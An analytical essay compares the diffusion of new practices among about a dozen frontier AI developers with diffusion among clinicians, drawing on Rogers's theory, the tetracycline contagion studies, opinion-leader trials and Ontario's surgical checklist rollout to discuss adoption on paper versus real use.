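# How new practices spread among a few frontier AI developers compared with millions of clinicians

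## Who adopts a new practice in medicine and in frontier AI

Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a population of adopters, the people or organisations that decide to put it into use. Medicine has far more adopters than frontier AI. A new treatment changes patient care only when very many clinicians change what they do. A new method for training or testing the most capable AI systems can reach most of those systems through about a dozen frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Researchers developed most diffusion theory by studying farmers, doctors and other large populations whose members decide more or less independently. It is unclear how much of that theory applies to a dozen rival companies that watch one another.

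*Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimated that the world had 15.1 million doctors, 33.2 million nurses and 2.4 million midwives in 2023, or about 51 million people in all. The uncertainty is large (13.1 to 18.2 million for doctors alone), and the World Health Organization's figure for nurses is lower, at almost 30 million (Abdelaziz, 2026, *WHO report forecasts global shortfall of 11.1 million health workers by 2030*). Not every clinician chooses which practices to adopt, since a nurse often follows a protocol that a hospital has set, but a change in worldwide practice must still take at least many thousands of separate decisions.

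### Rogers's account of diffusion

Everett Rogers, an American sociologist who began by studying how Iowa farmers took up new methods, gave the standard account of how new practices spread in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The share of a population that has adopted a practice usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few people adopt at first because few have a neighbour or colleague who can tell them how the practice worked out. Adoption speeds up as adopters become numerous enough to persuade others, then slows when few holdouts remain. In the simplest version, the number of new adoptions in a month is proportional to the number of adopters multiplied by the number of non-adopters, so adoption is fastest when half the population has adopted.

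Rogers divided adopters into five categories by when they adopt relative to the average: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). Opinion leaders, whose example or advice changes what their peers do, are mostly early adopters. The percentages are a convention based on dividing a bell curve at its standard deviations, and they make little sense for a group as small as twelve companies, where 2.5% is less than one company.

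The categories have a weakness in large populations too. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed the research on diffusion in health services in 2004 and noted a "lack of empirical evidence for the widely cited 'adopter traits'", in a passage quoted in the *RAMESES publication standards*, a guide to writing such reviews. They also cautioned that findings about product innovation in companies generalise poorly to service organisations that change how they work. The caution may also apply to AI safety methods, which likewise change how an organisation works.

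Rogers's other well-known list concerns the innovation itself. He held that five attributes, as potential adopters perceive them, affect how fast it spreads. *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach*, a study of an electronic tool for diagnosing sick children in Burkina Faso, used the list to organise its findings and defines the attributes roughly as follows:

- Relative advantage: how much better the new practice seems than the one it replaces.
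- Compatibility: how well it fits the adopter's existing work and mandate.
- Complexity: how hard it seems to understand or use.
- Trialability: whether an adopter can test it on a small scale first.
- Observability: how visible its results are.

Some of these look unfavourable for AI safety methods. A doctor who prescribes a good antibiotic sees patients recover within days. A company that tests a model for its ability to help with a biological attack may see no attack, which is the desired result but also what it would most likely have seen without the test. Trialability looks favourable, because a developer can try a new test on one model before committing to use it on all of them.

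Rogers treated decisions made by organisations separately from those made by individuals. He called an individual's choice, such as a farmer choosing a seed, an optional decision. In a collective decision the members of a group reach a consensus, and in an authority decision a few people with power or expertise choose for everyone else. Inside an organisation the process has two phases. During initiation, someone identifies a problem and finds an innovation that might fit it. During implementation, the organisation adapts the innovation and its own structure to each other, the staff work out what the change means for them, and the practice eventually becomes routine. The decision to adopt falls between the two phases, so an organisation can adopt something and never get it working.

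### The 17-year lag

The best-known estimate of how long research takes to reach clinical practice is 17 years. The source usually cited is *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), which examined nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack. For each procedure, it divided the current rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial was published. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so a practice starting from zero would need 15.6 years to reach a 50% rate of use. Other studies had found that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews, papers and textbooks, which left 9.3 years for the step from there into practice. The 17-year figure is a sum of such stages, with estimates for the earlier ones taken from separate studies.

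The rates behind the average vary very widely. Going by the dates in the paper's table and reference list, use of thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots after a heart attack, grew by about 1.1 percentage points a year, and cholesterol screening by about 5.9. The same straight-line method would bring them to 50% after 45 years and 8.5 years respectively. The choice of what to average also matters, since the mean of the nine durations is about 20 years, whereas the mean of the nine rates implies 15.6. A straight line is also an odd model for adoption, which Rogers describes as slowest at the beginning.

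Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of time lags in health research and found few that they could compare. Some studies measured from ethical approval, others from a patent or a first publication. Some ended at a clinical guideline, others at the approval of a drug for sale, and only one ended at implementation in practice. Three separate estimates were 17 years, but they covered different parts of the process, and Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement might partly reflect the difficulty of tracing longer lags. They also pointed out that one component of Balas and Boren's total was a range of 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

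Their warning has had limited effect. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, examined 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite Balas and Boren, and 77 of them repeated the 17-year figure. More recent work suggests that the order of magnitude was about right for some practices. *So what?*, a paper on the impact of implementation research, reports that Khan and colleagues studied five cancer control measures and found an average of 15 years from publication to implementation, with a range from 13 years for advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the delay is often longer than a decade and varies greatly between practices.

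A short lag is not always good. Morris and colleagues mention that for 25 years doctors widely gave lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked.

### How many frontier developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how the term is defined. One test is whether a company has published a frontier safety framework, a policy for how it will check its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of AI organisations promised to publish such frameworks. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, had twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

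Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) had counted thirteen two months earlier in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. No company had withdrawn its framework in between. Their count includes Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research laboratory that is neither a Seoul signatory nor on METR's list.

Twenty organisations signed at Seoul or joined later. Besides the twelve, METR lists six signatories that had not published a framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

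A count by capability is much smaller, at three companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into an index that gives each model a single score. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of this index, with Google's newest model close behind.

The counts differ because signing a commitment, publishing a policy and building a leading model are separate things. Several companies with frameworks have no model near the top of Epoch's index. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies with some of the strongest models that anyone can download, were on neither list in late 2025. "About a dozen" is a reasonable working figure for the adopters of a safety method, though it leaves out some companies whose choices matter a good deal and counts others that have little influence.

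### How long a small group covers most of the risk

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek matter because they release open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify the models, and the developers can no longer enforce any safeguard. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a method that a dozen companies used might cover nearly all of the most capable systems for only a short time.

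The most recent estimate comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the time, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models trailed by two to six months at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

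Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the period since January 2026. The gap seems to be wider for computer hacking and defence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, one of the six Seoul signatories that METR listed without a framework. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

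All of these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the laboratories' internal models longer. Hardware also limits who can use a release. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a recommended set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Most people who download the model could not run a set-up that large.

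Safeguards at the frontier developers probably delay misuse by outsiders by three to seven months at any given level of capability, unless open-weight developers adopt comparable ones. Each new generation of models brings another such delay, so the same few companies still decide how each new ability is first released. They have more lasting control over dangers that arise inside their own laboratories, from models that nobody else has yet. In either case, the pace of medicine would be far too slow. If a safety method took even one year to spread from the first frontier developer to the last, people could probably already download models as capable as those the late adopters had released without it.

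### Three questions about any case of diffusion

To compare how doctors, AI companies, steel makers and carmakers adopt a new practice, it helps to ask who decides, what makes others follow, and whether people actually use the practice after that decision.

Counting clinicians and AI companies doesn't always show who decides to adopt a practice. An individual doctor, a hospital committee or an insurer that refuses to pay for the alternative may determine what is prescribed. An AI company is a single adopter when its leadership sets a policy for all its models, but a research team may also start using a method that the leadership has never discussed. Advocates of a practice have to convince whoever makes the decision.

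In Rogers's theory, practices spread by contagion, meaning that earlier adoption among peers causes later adoption. The main alternative explanation is a common cause, such as a deadline, a law or a sales campaign, that leads many to adopt at around the same time without copying one another. Both can produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. Small groups of competitors may also show oligopolistic imitation, in which each company takes account of what the others do. A company may copy a rival for fear of falling behind, or it may wait for the rival to find out whether the practice works.

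The published evidence on AI is weakest on whether organisations use a practice after deciding to adopt it. An organisation can formally adopt a practice, by announcing it or signing up to it, without changing its daily work. Balas and Boren's percentages for medicine measure use, such as how often people received a vaccination or a screening test, whereas METR's list for AI shows formal adoption, because it records which companies have published a document.

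## Doctors and tetracycline, and later trials of opinion leaders

The belief that doctors pick up new practices from one another owes much to a 1950s study of the antibiotic tetracycline in four Illinois cities. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, sociologists working with Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, published results in a 1957 paper and then in a book, *Medical Innovation* (1966). They concluded that the drug had spread through conversations between colleagues, and fastest among the doctors with the most professional contacts. The study became a standard example of contagion. Several researchers have since reanalysed the data, and most found much weaker evidence that doctors followed the colleagues they talked to.

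### The study in four Illinois cities

The drug, tetracycline, went on sale in November 1953. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) describes how the researchers traced its spread in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. The team interviewed 126 of the 148 general practitioners, internists and paediatricians in these cities, the doctors most likely to find the drug useful. It added four doctors who called themselves specialists but mostly did general practice.

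Doctors remember poorly when they first prescribed a drug, so the team also checked local pharmacy records. About once a month for over a year, it looked at the prescriptions from three consecutive working days. It counted a doctor as adopting tetracycline on the date of their first prescription for it in this sample. That date could be too late, if the doctor had already prescribed the drug on a day the team didn't check, but it couldn't be too early. Five doctors had no prescriptions of any kind in the sample. Of the other 125, 109 had adopted tetracycline by the end of the study.

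To map the doctors' contacts, the interviewers asked each doctor where they usually turned for advice about therapy and which three or four colleagues they most often discussed cases with. They also asked each doctor to name three friends among their colleagues, according to *Galesburg Drug Study*, a description of the data from one of the cities. About half of the advisers and discussion partners the doctors named were outside the original sample, so the team interviewed 98 more doctors, bringing the total to 228.

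Doctors named by many colleagues adopted tetracycline sooner. By Burt's figures, those with four or more nominations adopted it after 5.8 months on average, compared with 10.4 months for those with none. Late adopters, roughly the last quarter in each city, made up 6% of the first group and 43% of the second. Coleman, Katz and Menzel also reported that doctors who advised each other or discussed cases tended to start prescribing at about the same time, mainly in the first five months. They thought doctors who could not yet judge the drug for themselves had formed a view of it with colleagues.

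### Imitation between doctors in similar positions

One doctor's decision might affect another's in at least two ways. Coleman, Katz and Menzel had assumed that doctors influence the people they talk to, which Burt calls cohesion. Burt tested an alternative, structural equivalence, in which doctors influence each other because they have the same pattern of ties to everyone else, even if they never speak. For example, two paediatricians might advise the same general practitioners. Either could replace the other, so when one adopts a new drug, the other has a reason to adopt it too.

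For each doctor, Burt estimated when the colleagues relevant to each theory had adopted tetracycline and checked how well this predicted the doctor's own adoption date. The dates for advisers and discussion partners barely predicted it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07 (zero means no relationship and one a perfect match). The coefficient for structurally equivalent doctors was higher, at 0.32, and each month of delay among them was associated with a delay of a little over half a month by the doctor. Adjusting for the doctor's age, reading habits and similar traits reduced the coefficients to 0.05 and 0.24.

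Burt also explained why the original study had found so much influence between colleagues in the early months. Coleman, Katz and Menzel had compared each doctor only with colleagues who had already adopted. A doctor who started in month two could be matched only with people who started in month one or two, so their dates were bound to be close. When Burt applied the same restriction, early adopters' dates correlated at 0.56 with those of their advisers and discussion partners. When he included the colleagues who adopted later or not at all, the correlation fell to 0.03.

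In his analysis, prominent doctors were not much more likely than others to be among the first third of adopters, but they were rarely among the last. This fits a wish not to fall behind colleagues of the same standing. They also had other reasons to adopt. Judging by traits such as age and the number of journals they read, 88% of the most prominent doctors were predisposed to adopt early, compared with 43% of the rest.

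I would not put much weight on the exact size of Burt's effect.

Burt had no adoption dates for doctors outside the pharmacy sample, who made up about 40% of the average doctor's comparison group, so he assigned each of them the date of a closely placed colleague. He also had to choose the rate at which influence faded with distance in the network, and in most of the cities he used a rate at or near the one that gave the strongest association. He called this method "exceedingly crude".

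He also did not think that either kind of contagion was the main reason tetracycline spread. Contagion alone would have produced a slow start, but the drug spread quickly from the beginning, even among doctors whom no colleague had named.

### How an advertising campaign can look like contagion

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) offered a simpler explanation, that the manufacturer had advertised heavily. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or about two a week. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives (detail men) to doctors' offices.

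Doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's verdict on tetracycline. It was chemically similar to two antibiotics they already used, and it cost patients the same. Doctors could soon see whether it worked. It also had fewer side effects, at a time when doctors were concerned about them. In 1952, after widely publicised reports of harm, a competing antibiotic called Chloromycetin had fallen from 38% of the market for such drugs to 5% in four months.

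The original researchers had paid little attention to marketing, although the project began as a marketing study. Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the American Medical Association's journal, and the Columbia bureau turned this into a sociological question. Coleman later recalled that he had never seen the four communities.

Advertising is a common cause in the sense introduced earlier. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. With a new drug the resemblance to contagion is closer, because adoption is gradual. Suppose that the doctors in a town never discuss drugs at all:

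1. A company advertises a new drug, and the effect of its advertisements builds up from month to month.
2. Doctors differ in how much advertising it takes to persuade them. A few need very little, most need a moderate amount and a few need a great deal, so the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve.
3. A researcher asks each doctor to name some colleagues and counts how many of those colleagues have adopted by each month. The count rises for nearly everyone, because adoption is rising across the town.
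4. The researcher pools the months. In month two, say, 10% of the average doctor's colleagues have adopted, and 4% of the remaining doctors adopt. In month eight the figures are 50% and 15%. Doctors now seem more likely to adopt when more of their colleagues have done so, although nobody has influenced anybody.

The solution is to compare doctors within the same month. If use spreads by contagion, then in month eight a doctor with 70% of colleagues already using the drug should be more likely to start than a doctor with 30%. This comparison can still mislead because people tend to choose colleagues who resemble them. Two doctors who read a lot of journals may name each other as discussion partners and both adopt early because of what they read.

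Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines and assumed that the effect of each page faded by 25% a month, the rate that fitted the data best. They then modelled the chance that each of 121 doctors would adopt tetracycline in a given month. They tried four measures of exposure to earlier adopters, two based on direct ties and two on structural equivalence. Without advertising in the model, all four showed contagion, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the greatest exposure as for doctors with none. With advertising included, none of the effects was statistically significant. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption in all four versions of the model, though less clearly in one of them.

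The advertising measure in this test has the same value for every doctor in a given month, so it would absorb the effect of anything else that grew over the same period, including talk about the drug that reached all doctors equally. The data show fairly well that doctors with more contacts who had adopted the drug were not noticeably quicker to adopt it than other doctors in the same month. Two earlier reanalyses, by Marsden and Podolny and by Strang and Tuma, had controlled for time in different ways and also found weak or insignificant effects. The case that advertising in particular drove adoption depends more on the history of Lederle's campaign and on what doctors said at the time.

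When doctors were asked where the original influence to use tetracycline came from, 57% credited detail men (drug company salesmen) and 7% credited colleagues. But 28% mentioned colleagues as their final source of information before adopting the drug, more than mentioned any other source, and 5% mentioned detail men. Van den Bulte and Lilien take these answers to mean that colleagues were a fairly minor influence. The answers could also mean that many doctors heard about the drug from a salesman and then checked with a colleague before using it. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that their model doesn't separate hearing about a drug from evaluating it, and so could miss a moderate effect at the evaluation stage.

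Their results also cast doubt on the idea that prominence itself made doctors adopt early. Once they accounted for how many journals a doctor received, the number of colleagues who had named that doctor did not help them predict adoption. Opinion leaders may have adopted early because they read more.

### A riskier drug in three large cities

If colleagues matter most when a decision is uncertain, tetracycline was a poor choice of drug for studying contagion. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a drug for a chronic viral infection that can damage internal organs and sometimes kills. Doctors could not tell quickly whether the drug was working. The director of one of the US National Institutes of Health had written an editorial urging restraint, because patients would need the treatment for a long time. Within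 17 months, 35% of the surveyed doctors had adopted it, compared with 87% for tetracycline.

The researchers surveyed doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York who had prescribed at least one of the two existing drugs for the disease. Each doctor could name up to eight colleagues they discussed the disease with and up to eight they referred patients to. A data company supplied monthly prescription records, including those of named colleagues who had not answered the survey. The manufacturer supplied the number of sales calls to each doctor in each month. This was a large improvement on the tetracycline data, which did not record how much marketing each doctor had received. The statistical model had a separate term for each month, to remove the effect of anything that changed for all doctors at once.

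Iyengar and colleagues still found contagion, but only when they measured it by how many prescriptions for the drug a doctor's contacts had written in the previous month. Whether those contacts had adopted the drug at all made no detectable difference. The estimates imply that each additional prescription by a contact raised a doctor's odds of adopting by roughly 1%, while an additional sales call raised them by about 45%. The contagion effect only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance, and only 65 of the 185 doctors in the analysis adopted the drug.

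The influence of colleagues' prescribing was clear only among doctors who gave themselves fairly low scores as opinion leaders, about 43% of the sample. Doctors who rated themselves highly tended to adopt early but paid less attention to what colleagues prescribed. These self-ratings were a poor guide to which doctors colleagues turned to, with a correlation of only 0.32 between the two measures. The doctors whom colleagues named most often also adopted early, but they seemed no less responsive to their peers than anyone else. Asking colleagues is therefore a better way to find opinion leaders than relying on self-ratings.

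The survey's timing leaves some doubt about cause and effect. It went out two months before the drug's launch in San Francisco but ten months after launch in the other two cities, where some doctors may have named a colleague because that colleague already had experience with the drug. Still, the contrast with tetracycline is plausible. A colleague who keeps prescribing a risky drug has presumably seen no disaster, which is useful to know when the full results will take years. In a follow-up study described by MSI, a marketing research institute, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi reported evidence that doctors both learned about a new product's risks and benefits from others and were under pressure from social norms.

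### Randomised trials of opinion leaders

Experiments avoid many of these problems. If researchers randomly choose which hospitals get help from an opinion leader, advertising and friendships between similar doctors should not differ systematically between the groups.

Jonathan Lomas and colleagues ran one of the best-known trials, *Opinion Leaders vs Audit and Feedback to Implement Practice Guidelines* (1991), in 16 community hospitals in Ontario. A Canadian guideline recommended giving more women with a previous caesarean section the chance to give birth vaginally. In one group of hospitals, doctors nominated influential colleagues, who then promoted the guideline locally. In a second group, doctors received reviews of their own records, a method called audit and feedback. A third group served as the control. After two years, the rate of attempted labour was 46% higher with opinion leaders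 than in the control group, and the rate of vaginal birth was 85% higher. Audit and feedback made no difference. With only 16 hospitals divided among three groups, a few unusual ones could have affected the result considerably.

Later trials suggest that a smaller effect is typical. Gerd Flodgren and colleagues (2019) reviewed 24 of them in *Local opinion leaders*, published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The median improvement in how often professionals followed the recommended practice was about 11 percentage points, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 61%. The middle half of the results ran from about 3.5 to 14.6 points. Most of the trials gave little detail about what the opinion leaders had done, so it is hard to know why some succeeded and others didn't.

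An improvement of this size is worth having, but it supports a narrower claim than Coleman, Katz and Menzel made. In the trials, somebody identified respected doctors and recruited them to promote a practice that experts already recommended. The results show that doctors recruited this way can change what their colleagues do, but not that new practices usually spread because an opinion leader happens to adopt them first.

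### What an opinion leader does in a large profession

In theory, an opinion leader can set off a cascade, a chain of adoptions in which each one makes others more likely. The leader hears about a practice from outside the local group, through a journal, a conference or a salesman, and tries it. Colleagues who are unsure ask how it went, and they adopt the practice on less evidence than they would otherwise need because they trust the leader's judgement. Some of them then influence their own colleagues in the same way. How far the practice spreads depends on how many others each new adopter persuades.

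Parts of this picture fit the data from the three large cities. Advice seems to have run mostly in one direction, since only three of the 204 discussion ties between respondents were mutual. The spread of influence from doctor to doctor also appears to have stopped after nine months. Doctors kept adopting, but the average non-adopter's exposure to adopters stopped growing because hardly anyone had named the new adopters. The same pattern could appear if well-connected doctors adopted early for reasons of their own. Iyengar and colleagues also mention a simulation by Watts and Dodds in which the people who set off a sudden burst of adoption were not necessarily the best connected.

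An opinion leader can save other doctors time without starting a long chain of influence. Coleman, Katz and Menzel thought that even in the 1950s a doctor's main difficulty was sorting through too much information. A busy practitioner who trusts a well-read colleague can skip much of that work. This benefit is greatest when thousands of people would otherwise each do the same reading. A large company can pay staff to follow everything that a dozen rivals publish, so it has less need for an opinion leader.

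Opinion leaders can also reach doctors whom no campaign has the means to visit. Lederle could afford to contact practically every doctor in the country, and there is little sign that tetracycline needed opinion leaders. The Ontario guideline had no manufacturer or sales force behind it, and local opinion leaders made a substantial difference there. Opinion leaders are needed for this almost only when adopters are many and scattered, since one person could speak to the relevant staff at a dozen AI companies in a few weeks.

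Vouching for a practice's safety is different, because a small group can be just as uncertain as a large one. A local colleague is persuasive partly because they treat similar patients under similar conditions, which a famous researcher at a distant hospital may not. Companies that build similar products could learn from one another in the same way if they share their results and believe their competitors. Burt's form of imitation requires only two adopters who could replace each other and who know what the other is doing, so it can also happen in a small population.

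## Hospitals that adopt a practice on paper

Each doctor in the tetracycline study could decide alone whether to prescribe the drug, but other medical practices need a decision by the whole hospital. One surgeon can't run a hospital's quality programme, and a checklist read aloud in the operating room is no use unless everyone there takes part. In these cases the hospital's management decides, which puts the hospital in much the same position as an AI company. Both have reputations to protect, and their staff still have to change how they work after management decides.

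### Quality programmes in American hospitals

Total quality management is a business strategy for reducing errors and improving performance, and each organisation chooses which practices to include. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used surveys and archival records from more than 2,700 American hospitals to study which version each hospital adopted and what followed.

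Their central measure was conformity. AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the paper, describes it as how closely a hospital's quality practices matched the pattern other adopters had introduced. A hospital that chose an unusual mix of practices to suit its own problems would score low. The researchers compared conformity with the date of adoption and with measures of two outcomes, efficiency and legitimacy (others' acceptance of the hospital as properly run).

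Early adopters tailored the programme to their needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the standard form and gained legitimacy from doing so. The researchers also predicted that conformity would go with lower efficiency, and AcaWiki reports strong support for their framework overall.

Many hospitals belonged to an alliance or a larger hospital system, and contact with these partners seemed to have opposite effects at different times. Early adopters were predicted to conform less if more of their partners had adopted, and late adopters to conform more. One possible reason is that partners at first shared their experience of what worked, and later shared expectations of what a respectable hospital should have. A count of adopters alone would show the same contagion in both periods.

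These are associations, so they do not prove that copying made hospitals less efficient. Late adopters may have been worse managed to begin with, and if so, they would have gained less from any version of the programme.

### Pressures that make organisations alike

Late adopters' behaviour makes more sense if a hospital can benefit from having a programme that does little to improve its work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar even though their managers are trying to change them. They named three processes. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a major funder. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who can't tell what works may copy an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring similar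 training and ideas of good practice to every employer.

The three pressures only partly match the distinction between contagion and a common cause. Mimetic pressure is a form of contagion, whereas coercive pressure from a new law is a common cause. Normative pressure can be either, because two hospital directors may agree on a practice because they talked to each other or because they went to the same kind of school. Hospitals can adopt a practice under any of these pressures even if it doesn't work.

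*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how an organisation can keep such a practice for years without using it much. An organisation gains legitimacy and resources by matching widely shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. Outsiders can easily check whether a hospital has a safety committee or a written policy, but they find it much harder to check how staff treat a patient in an operating theatre at night. The formal structure can therefore become separated from the daily work without anyone lying, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They argued that organisations built around such beliefs reduce their internal coordination and control to maintain their legitimacy, since close inspection might reveal the gap between policy and practice.

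### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist shows how quickly a practice can spread on paper. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are physical checks, such as whether staff have given antibiotics within the last hour and counted the sponges. Others require people to talk to each other, as when everyone in the room gives their name and role or the surgeon says what might go wrong.

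*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist between October 2007 and September 2008 in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

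Each hospital had considerable help. A local investigator led the project with management's support, and a data collector worked on it full time. The central team sent a training video, held a teleconference with each hospital and visited all of them. Each hospital introduced the checklist in only one to four operating rooms.

Even so, staff often missed steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, including the antibiotics and the sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% before the checklist to 57% after it.

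At one hospital, following the steps more often seems to have improved results. The share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Elsewhere the link is less clear. One hospital in a high-income country already carried out all six measures for 94% of patients and did not improve on that with the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The fall could be due to better teamwork, chance, or staff knowing they were in a study.

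When the results for the surgical safety checklist appeared in January 2009, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up nationwide programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Within a few years, almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it, so the figure does not show how many were using it.

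### Adoption by every hospital in Ontario

Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. A hospital without one would have had to publish a zero. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals, nearly all of those that perform surgery in the province. All 101 introduced a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010, and 37 did so in April 2010 alone, the first month that the published figures cover. The reporting requirement was clearly a common cause of these adoptions, because it put coercive pressure on every hospital.

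Most hospitals also used a standard checklist. Of the 92 that sent the researchers a copy of theirs, 79 used the Canadian Patient Safety Institute's version, four used the World Health Organization's, and nine had written their own.

Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period, but patients' outcomes hardly changed.

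| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of data on complications | Staff trained for the study | Administrative health records |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives. But a study of more than 200,000 operations would very probably have detected anything close to the halving that the pilot hospitals reported.

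### Why the results differed

The explanation closest to Meyer and Rowan's theory is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance, usually through a coordinator, often a nurse, who noted whether the team had completed the checklist. The Hospitalist covered the study's accompanying editorial, by Lucian Leape of Harvard, under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

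Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They concluded that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and that staff often recorded it as complete when it was not. They chose participants to cover different professions and types of hospital, so the interviews show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

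A Dutch study that Urbach and colleagues describe found that teams at one hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, even though it was mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams had completed it, and did not fall for the rest. That contrast surely exaggerates the benefit, because a team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding badly is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whatever the team does.

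Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the checklist. The province did not require team training or standardise how hospitals introduced it, but Urbach and colleagues note that its approach followed the World Health Organization's advice and resembled what many other places did. If Ontario's approach was too weak to work, many other programmes probably were too.

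Short follow-up is a less convincing explanation. The main comparison covered only the fourth to sixth months after each hospital introduced its checklist, and teams may need longer to change their habits. But the pilot hospitals began recording results in the first week of use and still reported a large improvement. Urbach and colleagues also found similar results over longer and shorter periods. Hospitals that adopted early, which might have been more enthusiastic, did no better than late adopters. This differs from the pattern in quality management, though only about two years separated Ontario's first adopters from its last.

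The pilot study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that improved care during those months would count in the checklist's favour. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff could know about the study without one present. The numbers of deaths were also small, roughly 58 before the checklist and 31 after, going by the rates at each hospital. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance.

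Hospitals that already provide good care have less to gain from the checklist. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a report from a 500-bed hospital in Chile, found almost 30% lower odds of death after the checklist was introduced and suggests that it may help most where standards are not yet high. Ontario's low death rate partly reflects easier operations, since about 60% of its patients went home the same day. Among those who stayed in hospital, deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was still a small and non-significant change. The easier mix of patients therefore can't explain much of the gap in results.

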